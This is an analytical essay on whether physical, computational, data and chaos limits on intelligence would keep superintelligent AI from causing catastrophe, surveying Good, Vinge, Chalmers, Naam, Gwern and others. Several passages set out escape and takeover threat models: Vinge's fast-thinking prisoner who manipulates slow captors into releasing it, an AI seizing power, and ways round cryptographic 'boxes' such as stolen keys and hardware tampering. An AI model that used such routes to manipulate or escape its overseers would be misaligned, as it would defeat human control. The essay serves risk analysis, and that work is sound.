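# Whether limits on intelligence would make AI safe

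## The objection from limits, and what it would have to show

A number of AI researchers expect superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. Some of them fear that it could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. They usually expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which people repeatedly use AI to build better AI. The statistician I. J. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. A common objection is that limits on intelligence, whether from physics, computation, the supply of data, or the unpredictability of the world, will stop AI from improving before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

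Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who turned to brain theory, made a version of this objection. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a forum page that lists objections with a short answer under each, quotes him at length. He grants that a computer might design a computer faster than itself, but he thinks this would not lead to infinitely fast machines, or even to machines faster than anything people could ever build. Exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially, and all three are limited. Hawkins adds that intelligence comes largely from experience and training in particular domains, so even a brilliantly designed machine would need time to learn.

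The same forum list quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who sees no reason to single AI out because "we already have billions of humans". He doubts that one more kind of general mind would add much to those billions, but he doesn't posit a physical barrier there. The economist Robin Hanson compares minds to cities, which have many interdependent parts and improve gradually because nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once. His argument is about the pace of improvement, and slow improvement can still lead to very high intelligence.

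A careful objector would add that, for some abilities, there is a point beyond which having more lets their owner do little more. Human hands do far more than a chimpanzee's, yet a robot with a thousand perfectly dexterous hands would hardly threaten civilisation, because people can already do most of what dexterity makes possible. Intelligence may be similar. The limit that matters would then be on what thinking can achieve in the world, however clever a machine could become, and people, with their laboratories, institutions and computers, may already be close to it.

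### Six kinds of ceiling

Most of these arguments assume a ceiling, a level of ability that a system cannot pass, whatever sets it. Quite different things could set it, and the differences decide how much comfort anyone should take. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes six:

1. Limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn things, could lose a game that starts out unbalanced, and might find some prediction problems intractable, especially where the system is chaotic or full of other agents.
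2. Limits of intelligence per unit of resource. With the best possible algorithms and hardware, a mind still has only so much to run on. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it is slow.
3. Limits of the hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. Limits of the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may get much less out of a given amount of computation than some other design would.
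5. Limits of training data. The data that exist, or that developers could gather along the way, leave out a good deal, particularly context and the things people know but cannot put into words. A system could be very intelligent and still have no means of learning certain skills.
6. Earlier limits. The climb may stall before any of these because of weaknesses in the AI that began it.

Hawkins's point about matter, energy and time belongs under the second heading, where the relevant scale is a star, and his point about training belongs under the fifth. Nobody can raise the first two limits, but the second looks far above human level, and the first would keep people safe only if the point about returns holds. The other four could plausibly be near or below human level, which makes them better candidates for keeping people safe, but each depends on a particular way of building AI or starting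 point. Builders can change chips or algorithms, collect different data, or start again from a better system. So an objector who relies on a low limit also has to explain why it would stay low.

Ord's list also raises a problem for the other side. He notes that discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes assume that it would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. But an explosion could level off well below those limits, and two explosions could level off at different heights. He also distinguishes ceilings on intelligence from limits on the pace of improvement. He thinks the most likely limit on pace is a minimum generation time, the time that one round of recursive self-improvement takes.

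### Where the ceiling lies and where the danger starts

That some ceiling exists is common ground. Ord reports a general expectation that recursive self-improvement will level off somewhere. The dispute is about a second quantity, the danger threshold, which is the least ability with which a system could cause a catastrophe, given its speed, number of copies, access and aims. Access means the actions that the system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical reach. Write C for the ceiling and D for the danger threshold. The objection then has this form:

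- Every AI system has a finite ceiling C.
- C lies below D.
- So no AI system can cause a catastrophe.

The first line is easy to accept, but it doesn't show on its own that AI would be safe. Every car has a top speed, and cars still kill people. The objection therefore depends on the second line, and to support it an objector has to say roughly where the limit on intelligence is.

D also moves. A model that answers exam questions on an isolated computer may have no reachable danger threshold. The same model could instead run as an agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. If it also has access to a bank account and a laboratory's ordering system, its threshold drops even though its ability has not changed. The threshold drops again if the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend.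 A claim that C lies below D therefore always applies to some range of deployments, and an objector who wants general reassurance needs it to hold for the careless ones.

People making this argument often substitute a third quantity, headroom, for D. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the ceiling for that task. Hawkins's question about machines "faster than anything humans could ever build" and Deutsch's remark about billions of humans are both close to questions about headroom. But safety depends on how C compares with D, and the human level matters only indirectly. A machine could have plenty of headroom and remain harmless if D is far above the level of the best people. If D is at or below the human level, as it might be for a system that runs very fast or in very many copies, a lack of headroom would not protect anyone.

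We can imagine a world in which being more intelligent than a human gives no advantage. Suppose the universe consists of a white room and a heap of children's building blocks. A mouse could do nothing of note there. A chimpanzee could throw the blocks about and perhaps stack a few. A person could build towers, walls and a crude house, and with enough time might work out how to sharpen a block or light a fire. A superintelligent robot could make nothing there that the person could not. Noughts and crosses is similar, since anyone who has learned to play it properly can draw against any opponent.

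In the room of blocks, the objection would be right about ability (though a quick enough robot could still grab all the blocks first). There are some reasons to doubt that the real world resembles the room. People have not yet managed to do everything that is physically possible, and differences in ability between people still affect what they achieve, which we would not expect if the returns had already run out. But this second observation concerns only the slope near the human level. There could still be a plateau not far above the cleverest person alive, and we can't use the observation to work out how high D is.

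People who dismiss the objection need the same kind of evidence, and they often don't give it. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* answers Hawkins's argument by saying that physical limits exist but "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system". That may well be true, but it is a claim about where the limits lie, and it is given without a calculation or source.

*AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), has a related weakness. It sorts doubts about AI risk by the type of mistaken thinking behind them. Even if every diagnosis is correct, the doubters could still be right, because bad reasoning can lead to a true conclusion. Refuting "there is a ceiling, so we are safe" therefore leaves open whether the ceiling is low enough to make us safe. One doubt they discuss is that intelligence has no core to formalise and is merely a bundle of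 rules of thumb for particular tasks. They answer that even so, "a machine with a mastery of our embedded heuristics is still clearly dangerous". This amounts to claiming that D is no higher than the human level, but they give no argument for it. They do better when they observe that the leading systems of the time did not seem to be hitting limits so long as computation kept growing. This is some evidence about C, though it shows only that the ceiling was above the systems of 2023.

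If neither side can estimate C or D with any precision, it makes sense to spread probability over a range of values for each. Learning that C is finite barely changes those probabilities, because hardly anyone had taken an infinite C seriously.

### What the older arguments assumed

Hawkins describes his target as the idea of "infinite (or at least extremely large) intelligence". His reasoning rules out the infinite version, but the founding texts defend the extremely large one, and he would need numbers to rule that out.

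Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition is a comparison with people, and a finite lead satisfies it. Good's next step was that designing machines is itself one of those intellectual activities, so such a machine could design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. "Far behind" is a finite distance as well. (Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about that, which counts against his sense of pace and has little bearing on the height of any ceiling.)

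In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes existing models of the future useless. This definition doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, he recalled, most participants expected hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. If the minority was right, the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain it. Computers would become very powerful, but there would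 be no runaway growth in intelligence.

That proposed ceiling has a mechanism, a rough height and a date, so later events can count against it, and some have. Ord cites AI systems that have found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and more efficient ways to multiply matrices, so at least part of the design work can be automated.

One version of the singularity is literally infinite. If each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The best-known writers on this version do not seem to believe it will happen. Ord says he is unsure whether anyone working in the field does, and he quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the writer most associated with the singularity, on how hard it would be to get infinite knowledge "from a finite world".

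*The Singularity* (David Chalmers, 2010), the fullest philosophical treatment, explicitly allows for limits on intelligence. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument that AI+ would lead to AI++ relies on a "proportionality thesis" that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold indefinitely. It can fail after, say, a hundred steps, as long as those steps are enough to reach AI++.

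Chalmers then sorts the ways in which superintelligence might fail to arrive into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles come in three overlapping forms. People may already be at or near the upper limit of intelligence; higher intelligence may be possible but people may be unable to create it; or returns may diminish. Chalmers's example of diminishing returns is a 10 per cent gain that leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, these gains never add up to more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations follow. Gains that shrink fast enough can therefore create a ceiling without any other barrier. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of these obstacles, but he finds the proportionality thesis fairly plausible and expects 10 per cent gains to bring breakthroughs that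 make the next gain larger.

Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that improves itself does not also improve the abilities that matter. Programming skill might improve greatly while skill at science, persuasion or war stays about the same. Manifestation obstacles arise if the capacity to build better systems exists but nobody exercises it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of desire or a deliberate ban. These have nothing to do with limits on intelligence. Chalmers thinks motivational obstacles are the most likely to stop an intelligence explosion, meaning that people or machines are more likely to choose not to go on than to be prevented by nature.

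Chalmers argues against the idea that people are already near the upper limit of intelligence, because it would be surprising if evolution had reached that limit so recently. This is a decent reason to expect that some higher intelligence is possible, but it gives no estimate of how much higher, and it does not address the version of the objection in which the outside world limits what more thinking can achieve. The obstacles he considers are obstacles to AI++, which is a very high bar. A system that stalled 21 per cent above the best human would count as a failed explosion on his scheme, but whether it could cause a catastrophe would still depend on D. He also says that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce at least some of an explosion's effects. He thinks opponents should say which obstacle they rely on, and proponents should make the case that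 it will not arise.

### Two senses of "beyond human problem-solving"

People who fear superintelligence often describe it as beyond human problem-solving. This can mean that the system solves problems people cannot. It can also mean that the system is itself a problem people cannot solve, because they cannot predict it well enough, understand it, or correct it once it goes wrong.

A system can outperform people and still be easy to control. A chess program finds moves that no grandmaster would find, but anyone can close the program. Vinge described the reverse case. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs faster, and he asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house with a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally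 led to release. The prisoner needs no insight that a person could not have. This is only a thought experiment, and it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and that the captors act on the advice. But if it is even roughly right, people could fail to control a system whose thinking is faster than theirs but no better.

A ceiling close to the human level would rule out the first condition for most tasks. It would rule out the second only if systems were hard to manage solely because they were cleverer than their managers. Good seems to have had the second condition in mind when he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make. He added the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which means people would rely on the machine for the solution.

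## Limits from physics and computational complexity

We can put numbers on Hawkins's point about energy, because physics sets a minimum cost for one basic step of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that erasing a bit of information, a single 0 or 1, always releases at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is roughly 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Computers erase bits all the time. The forum post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* gives the example of a machine that adds two eight-bit numbers and then discards the inputs. The machine turns sixteen bits into about eight, so it erases about eight.

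A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, a device with the same power supply could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that temperature. The physicist Jess Riedel argues in *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), interview notes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, that the relevant temperature is that of the skull and blood. Using it lowers the limit by only about 3 per cent.

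Estimates of the brain's computing are far lower. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, starts from the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that connect its nerve cells. Each cell probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through synapses every second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. The Landauer figure is about seven million times the 10¹⁵ estimate.

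That comparison is loose, partly because an erasure is not an arithmetic operation. If each operation erases several bits, 20 watts allows about 10²¹ operations a second. For the multiplier circuits in current digital chips, Carlsmith puts the figure closer to 10¹⁹, only a hundred times the top of the estimated range. The comparison is also loose because the estimates are of how many operations would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does, and the brain may not use anything like those operations.

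Landauer's principle doesn't strictly cap the brain's computing. In theory, a machine that rarely discards intermediate results could carry out very complicated computations with very few erasures. The physicist Jared Kaplan, whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, thought it very unlikely that replicating the brain would take many operations for each bit it erases. David Wolpert, who works on the physics of computation, was more cautious, calling researchers "basically clueless about how the brain's computation works" in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

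So the energy limit probably leaves machines a lot of room to compute more per watt than a brain does, though nobody knows how much. The limit also applies only per watt. A one-gigawatt power station supplies as much power as fifty million brains use, and Landauer's principle doesn't prevent one machine from using all of it. If Carlsmith's estimates are right, the Fugaku supercomputer had already passed the brain in raw computing power by 2020, when it performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. It was still far less capable than a person, because nobody knew what program would make it match one. A stronger objection is that for some problems, extra computing seems to add very little ability.

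### Problems that resist every known method

Complexity theory describes how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. Sorting a list by comparing its items takes roughly n log n steps, so computers can sort very long lists. A problem belongs to the class P if some method always solves it within a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³, and computer scientists usually treat such problems as tractable. The class NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, whether or not it can also find them quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

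Suppose a driver has to visit every city on a list and return home, and wants to know whether any route is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. Checking a proposed route only takes addition. Finding one by trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical, because 10 cities allow 181,440 round trips and 20 allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. Better methods exist, but nobody has found one whose running time stays within a fixed power of the number of cities for every list. Most experts believe no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

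A faster computer may help very little with problems that take exponentially many steps to solve. If a method takes n² steps for n items, a computer a million times as fast can handle a thousand times as many items in the same time. If the method takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster computer can handle only about 20 more items.

*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, uses these results to argue against fears of superintelligence. Its author points out that "intelligence" has no definition from which anyone could prove theorems about what an intelligent system can do. Hardness does have such a definition, and it covers every possible method, however clever the inventor. Since hard problems are so common, the author expects them to limit an AI much as they limit people. The author adds that developers could use hard problems to build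 "boxes that no intelligence can escape", as cryptographers already use them to stop anyone without the key from reading a message.

### Naam's argument about designing minds

More than ten years earlier, the novelist Ramez Naam had applied a similar idea to the design of AI itself in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He draws an analogy with chemistry, where simulating molecules is still difficult even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since chemists began using computers in the 1950s. Exact solutions are out of reach for more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. Even with the fastest and least accurate approximations, the work grows with the square of the problem's size. Naam suggests that designing minds may be similar, with doubling a mind's intelligence taking much more than double the work.

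For the n² case, he supposes that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. It can design a successor about 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, that successor can design one a further 19 per cent more intelligent, and the gains keep shrinking. His figures fit a rule in which each generation improves by the square root of the previous factor: √2 ≈ 1.41, then √1.41 ≈ 1.19, then about 1.09. The product of these factors is 2 raised to the power ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …. The exponent approaches 1, so the AI's descendants never exceed twice its intelligence.

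(An earlier version of the post had the AI designing a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a long reply by a pseudonymous essayist, objected that the AI could simply copy itself and get 100 per cent. The newer figures avoid this problem.)

Naam concludes that there would be no takeoff. That follows from his assumptions, but the ceiling C in his example is twice the intelligence of the first AI and four times that of the whole team, and he says explicitly that he means the team and not one person. Nothing in the example places C below the danger threshold D. Naam could reply that no early AI would start so high. Tens or hundreds of thousands of people contributed to its chips, materials and software, and he expects the first smarter-than-human AI to fall far short of all of them together. That seems reasonable, but it's a claim about where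 the AI starts, and it would be just as reasonable if design difficulty grew linearly.

His other main example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This loop helped sustain Moore's law, but each doubling took about as long as the one before. That is decent evidence against a sudden jump but weak evidence for a low ceiling, since something that keeps doubling at a constant rate has not levelled off.

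The novelist Hertling (2014), in a friendly reply titled *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, whose terms nobody knows precisely enough to settle the answer. There are now data on some of the terms. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but admits he could be wrong. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published that post, gives the opposing evidence in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in progress at the developer Anthropic, though this relied on unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of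 ability. The disagreement is mostly about pace, where growth equations matter more than complexity classes. Smith calls himself agnostic about the explosion and expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects either way.

### Testing the general argument step by step

Naam's argument concerns one task, the design of minds. Gwern reconstructs the more general argument, that hard problems will keep AI from mattering much, in eight steps:

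1. Most tasks that an intelligent being has to solve, whether it is a person or a machine, are in difficult classes such as NP-hard.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except when they are small.
3. So the best solver can handle only slightly larger problems than the others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small consequences, even in the long run.
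6. So an AI that became the best solver would have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences too.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AI will have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks the premises are doubtful or false. Some of the replies are much stronger than others.

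**Worst cases and exact answers.** A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns methods that must find the exact answer in every case, including the hardest. People rarely need such a method. Gwern cites an exact solution to the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) for 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that researchers had shown by 2007 to be at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that even if no method solves every instance quickly, a solver may find a regularity in the instance it faces, or avoid having to solve it. For example, a warehouse owner whose robots see badly can paint lines on the floor.

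Protein folding is one of Naam's examples of a hard problem. AlphaFold 2, a neural network, predicts the shapes of many proteins well by using patterns in known structures, without solving the exact physics. Similarly, programs play Go far better than people, even though deciding who wins from a given position is, in general, at least as hard as any problem in NP.

Some NP-hard problems are also hard to approximate. One is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city. If P ≠ NP and the distances between cities can be arbitrary numbers, no quick method can guarantee a route within even a thousand times the shortest. (Quick methods can do much better on real maps, where going straight to a city is never longer than going through another one.) Cryptographers also look for problems that seem hard for almost every key, so that an attacker can't count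 on getting an easy case. NP-hardness is therefore some evidence that a task will be difficult in practice, but it doesn't come close to showing that most useful tasks are out of reach.

Complexity classes are defined to ignore constant factors, such as how long each step takes. Two solvers can face the same rate of growth while one runs thousands of times faster because it has better code or specialised chips. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, says that P ≠ NP, if true, would limit all classical digital computers and plausibly human brains as well, so it doesn't separate people from machines. He argues that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, even if both were imperfect, and wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly.

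How much a constant-factor speedup helps depends on how the work grows with the problem's size, n. A thousandfold speedup allows a problem about 32 times as large if the work grows as n², but only about ten more items if it grows as 2ⁿ. In the second case, "only slightly larger" is fair, and the objector's third step still holds.

Naam's second post on the subject used graphs, drawn by a reader named Paul Baumbart, in which almost any non-linear difficulty made an AI's intelligence level off. The graphs left out any gain from new hardware over time. Gwern instead considers how much computing a given gain in intelligence requires. Under the n² rule, each doubling of intelligence requires four times as much computing. That is a large increase, but it doesn't set a fixed limit, and a capable system might well acquire more computers. The objection is stronger if the difficulty is exponential,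 because each doubling of computing then adds only the same fixed amount of intelligence, and energy will eventually run out. Nobody knows which rule is closer to the truth for designing minds, or whether a single rule covers the whole range.

A small advantage can decide a competition. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and take the whole prize, and a delivery company that cuts its costs by 2 per cent may beat rivals whose profit margins are not much larger than that. Gwern also compares animals by their number of neurons. A mouse has about 71 million, a cat about 760 million and a person about 86 billion. Cats do not seem eleven times as clever as mice, so the returns to extra neurons have presumably been diminishing, but humans were still able to reach the moon.

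I would not rely heavily on the neuron counts, because an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, and people owe much of their success to language and to what earlier generations worked out.

 The comparison does at least show that diminishing returns and very large consequences can go together.

**Advantages that accumulate.** Gwern's best example of a small edge growing comes from chess. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, had a rating of 3358. The gap is 476 points, so Komodo's expected score is

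1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94.

If we read this as a 94 per cent chance that Komodo wins each game, and treat the games as independent, Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of best-of-five matches against Carlsen. This estimate is rough, because an expected score also includes draws, and programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs.

Accumulation can also work against the stronger side. It helps Komodo here because a player can lose some games and still win the match. But a plan that required twenty wins in a row would succeed only about 29 per cent of the time, even with a 94 per cent chance of winning each game. A system trying to seize power might face either kind of contest, depending on whether people would notice a failed attempt and shut the system down. The example therefore shows that small advantages don't always stay small, but we can't use it to predict how an actual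 conflict would go.

**Many copies.** The seventh step fails if many systems together can achieve what one cannot. Training a Go champion takes many years and a large pool of children to choose from, whereas anyone with the program AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. Gwern argues that billions of machines with human ability would transform society without solving any larger instance of an NP-hard problem. Adding more systems doesn't automatically achieve more, though, and Naam has argued more recently that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

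These replies make the eight-step argument unsound, though its conclusion could still be true. Gwern says that showing that computing resources limit AI would require a much more detailed analysis, linking computing to performance on many tasks and then to economic, military or social results.

### A formal upper bound

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) tries to define the upper limit of intelligence directly. An earlier candidate was AIXI, a theoretical learner that prefers the simplest explanation of what it has observed. Other researchers had shown that the claim that AIXI is optimal depends on which computer is used to measure simplicity. Bennett thinks this is a general problem with treating software as a mind separate from its hardware, so he describes the learner as part of its environment.

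Bennett treats intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. Suppose someone sees that keys numbered 2, 4 and 6 open a door. "Keys 2, 4 and 6 open it" and "even-numbered keys open it" both fit, but the second rule is less specific and covers new cases. Bennett calls a rule "weaker" when it is compatible with more possible statements. He measures the weakness of a rule π as |E_π|, the size of the set E_π of possible statements compatible with it. He argues that, if every task is equally likely, the weakest rule that gives the correct answers has the best chance of generalising.

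A system's body and hardware also limit what it can express. They give it a finite vocabulary of facts, and a poor vocabulary may not be enough to express a good general rule. For a task γ with a set of correct outputs O_γ, Bennett defines the "utility of intelligence" as the largest value of |E_π| − |O_γ| among the correct rules π. His upper bound is the vocabulary that maximizes this utility, together with the weakest correct rule in it. No real system can reach the bound, because real vocabularies are finite and a very large one could make tasks intractable.

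Bennett adds that more intelligence is not always useful. Making a person more intelligent probably wouldn't improve their driving much, and no amount of intelligence would help anyone find meaning in random noise. These are sensible examples of tasks where more intelligence adds little, although a machine could still drive better than a person by reacting faster or never getting tired.

He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. The proof gives some support to "more limited", at least against theorists who imagined an ideal learner with no body, but "safer" doesn't follow from it. The bound applies to the best possible learner and doesn't include an estimate of how far above people that learner would be. A system could fall well short of the bound and still pass D. The result also depends on treating all tasks as equally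 likely, which is a strong assumption when some tasks matter much more than others.

### Problems that stay closed to everyone

Complexity theory shows, in Gwern's summary, that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". None of the replies above refutes this, or the separate results on chaos and undecidable questions. If P ≠ NP, there are problems for which no system will ever have a fast, fully general method, and some well-made ciphers may stay unbreakable even for a superintelligence, as *10 quick takes about AGI* also predicts.

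Pebblebed's boxes are therefore possible for actions that depend on a secret key. An AI that can't forge a digital signature can't issue an order that requires one, however clever it is. But Gwern's account of the US National Security Agency's methods, drawn from the documents Edward Snowden leaked, shows that spies seldom have to attack the mathematics. The agency intercepted computers in the post and added hardware to them, tapped the cables between data centres, exploited bugs before anyone else knew about them, and stole keys. An AI could try the same methods to get past a cipher, and the hardness of the underlying mathematical problem would not slow it down.

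## Limits on prediction, and what can be done without it

Hard problems take too many steps to solve, but chaos would limit prediction even with unlimited computing power. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about the present state grow exponentially with time. Because no measurement is exact, even someone who knew the system's rules perfectly could not forecast it for long.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

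Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple case. Three round disks stand in a triangle near the top of a pinball table, each with radius R = 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from its neighbours. The table is flat and frictionless, and the player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows like this:

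1. The ball strikes a disk at a distance b off centre, where b = R sin θ and θ is the angle between the ball's path and a line straight out from the disk's centre. If b is uncertain by a small amount db, then θ is uncertain by dθ = db / (R cos θ).
2. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so an error of dθ at the impact becomes an error of 2dθ in its new direction.
3. The ball then travels at least L before it meets another disk. By that time its position is uncertain by at least 2L dθ, which is at least (2L/R) db because cos θ is never more than 1.

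With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Suppose it begins at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one possible path hits the next disk in the centre, another misses it. Heninger leaves out any error in the ball's speed or initial direction, which would add to the uncertainty.

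More precision helps surprisingly little. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, would add only about nine more.

Heninger argues that nobody could, even in principle, measure the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would then make its velocity less certain. This overstates the quantum limit for something as heavy as a pinball. For a steel ball of about 80 grams, the principle alone would allow a precision nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres, although heat makes the atoms in the disks move by far more than that. The correction hardly matters, since ten million times more precision would only raise the number of predictable bounces from about 12 to about 22.

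### The weather

The weather is chaotic too, and people have spent much longer trying to predict it. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) puts the practical limit of forecasts at about ten days ahead, after it had grown by roughly one day per decade over the previous three or four decades.

In ordinary chaotic systems, better instruments always extend the forecast a little, so there is no absolute limit on prediction. The atmosphere may have one, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error the size of a whole weather system takes five days to ruin a forecast, an error the size of a thunderstorm takes two and a half days to grow that large, and each further step down in size takes half the time of the one before. These times never add up to more than ten days, however small the first error is, so even near-perfect instruments could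 not extend the forecast beyond that. For the real atmosphere, published estimates of the limit range from 7 to 15 days. Selz and Craig describe the process in physics-based simulations, where tiny errors grow in areas of rising air and released heat, then spread until they affect the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes the two-week limit. The researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions for forecasts of past weather, and the forecasts then stayed skilful for at least 33 days. They call this an "existence proof" for such starting conditions. Nobody has yet shown how to find them before the weather arrives, and Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, reports that other experts urged caution. Using an AI forecasting model may also have skewed the result. According to Eos' *AI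 Meets Its Match*, Selz and Craig found that AI weather models fail to reproduce the growth of tiny errors. Such a model could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

Even a 33-day horizon for weather forecasts would still be a limit. But scientists have worked with the two-week figure for more than half a century and still disagree about it, which should worry anyone whose safety depends on knowing exactly where a limit is.

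### What follows for a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a superintelligence that has as much thinking power, memory and computing as anyone likes but must still obey the laws of physics. If even that system can't predict the thirteenth bounce, nothing weaker can. They conclude that chaos sets a low limit on some abilities, and that people may already be fairly close to it.

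They say there are "undoubtedly many tasks" with ample headroom, and that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next April, but a forecaster can give a good estimate of how many wet days an average April has. Statistical prediction also fails for some systems, because their statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

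Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. Whether a whole brain amplifies atomic uncertainty into different behaviour is an open question, but Heninger and Johnson think some important behaviour is probably unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people and to gain "precise, long-term control over them". That seems right about precise, long-term control, but confidence tricksters manipulate people without it by watching how the victim reacts and changing the story.

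They also suggest that chaos might make it much harder to copy a brain in software. Copying a brain is one way to build a general AI, so this raises the upper bound on how hard building one could be. It matters less if developers succeed by another route, which they are trying to do.

So the argument from chaos establishes a low ceiling C for certain tasks. To conclude that AI would be safe, an objector would also have to show that every way AI could cause a catastrophe depends on one of those tasks.

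### Planning around chaos

People live in a chaotic world and have still built cities, won wars and wiped out smallpox, so chaos does not make planning useless. Critics who say the argument from chaos proves too much are therefore right about its crude version. An objector can still make a narrower claim, that people have already found nearly all the regularities anyone could use and only noise is left. This claim is consistent with everything people have achieved so far, but it leaves room for little more, so anyone who holds it should also expect human science and technology to stall soon.

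Another reply is that an agent can often avoid chaos or suppress it. Heninger himself makes the point about avoidance. Professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. Suppression works on a pendulum balanced upside down, which normally topples at the slightest touch but stays upright if someone vibrates its pivot fast enough. That person doesn't need to predict how the pendulum would have fallen.

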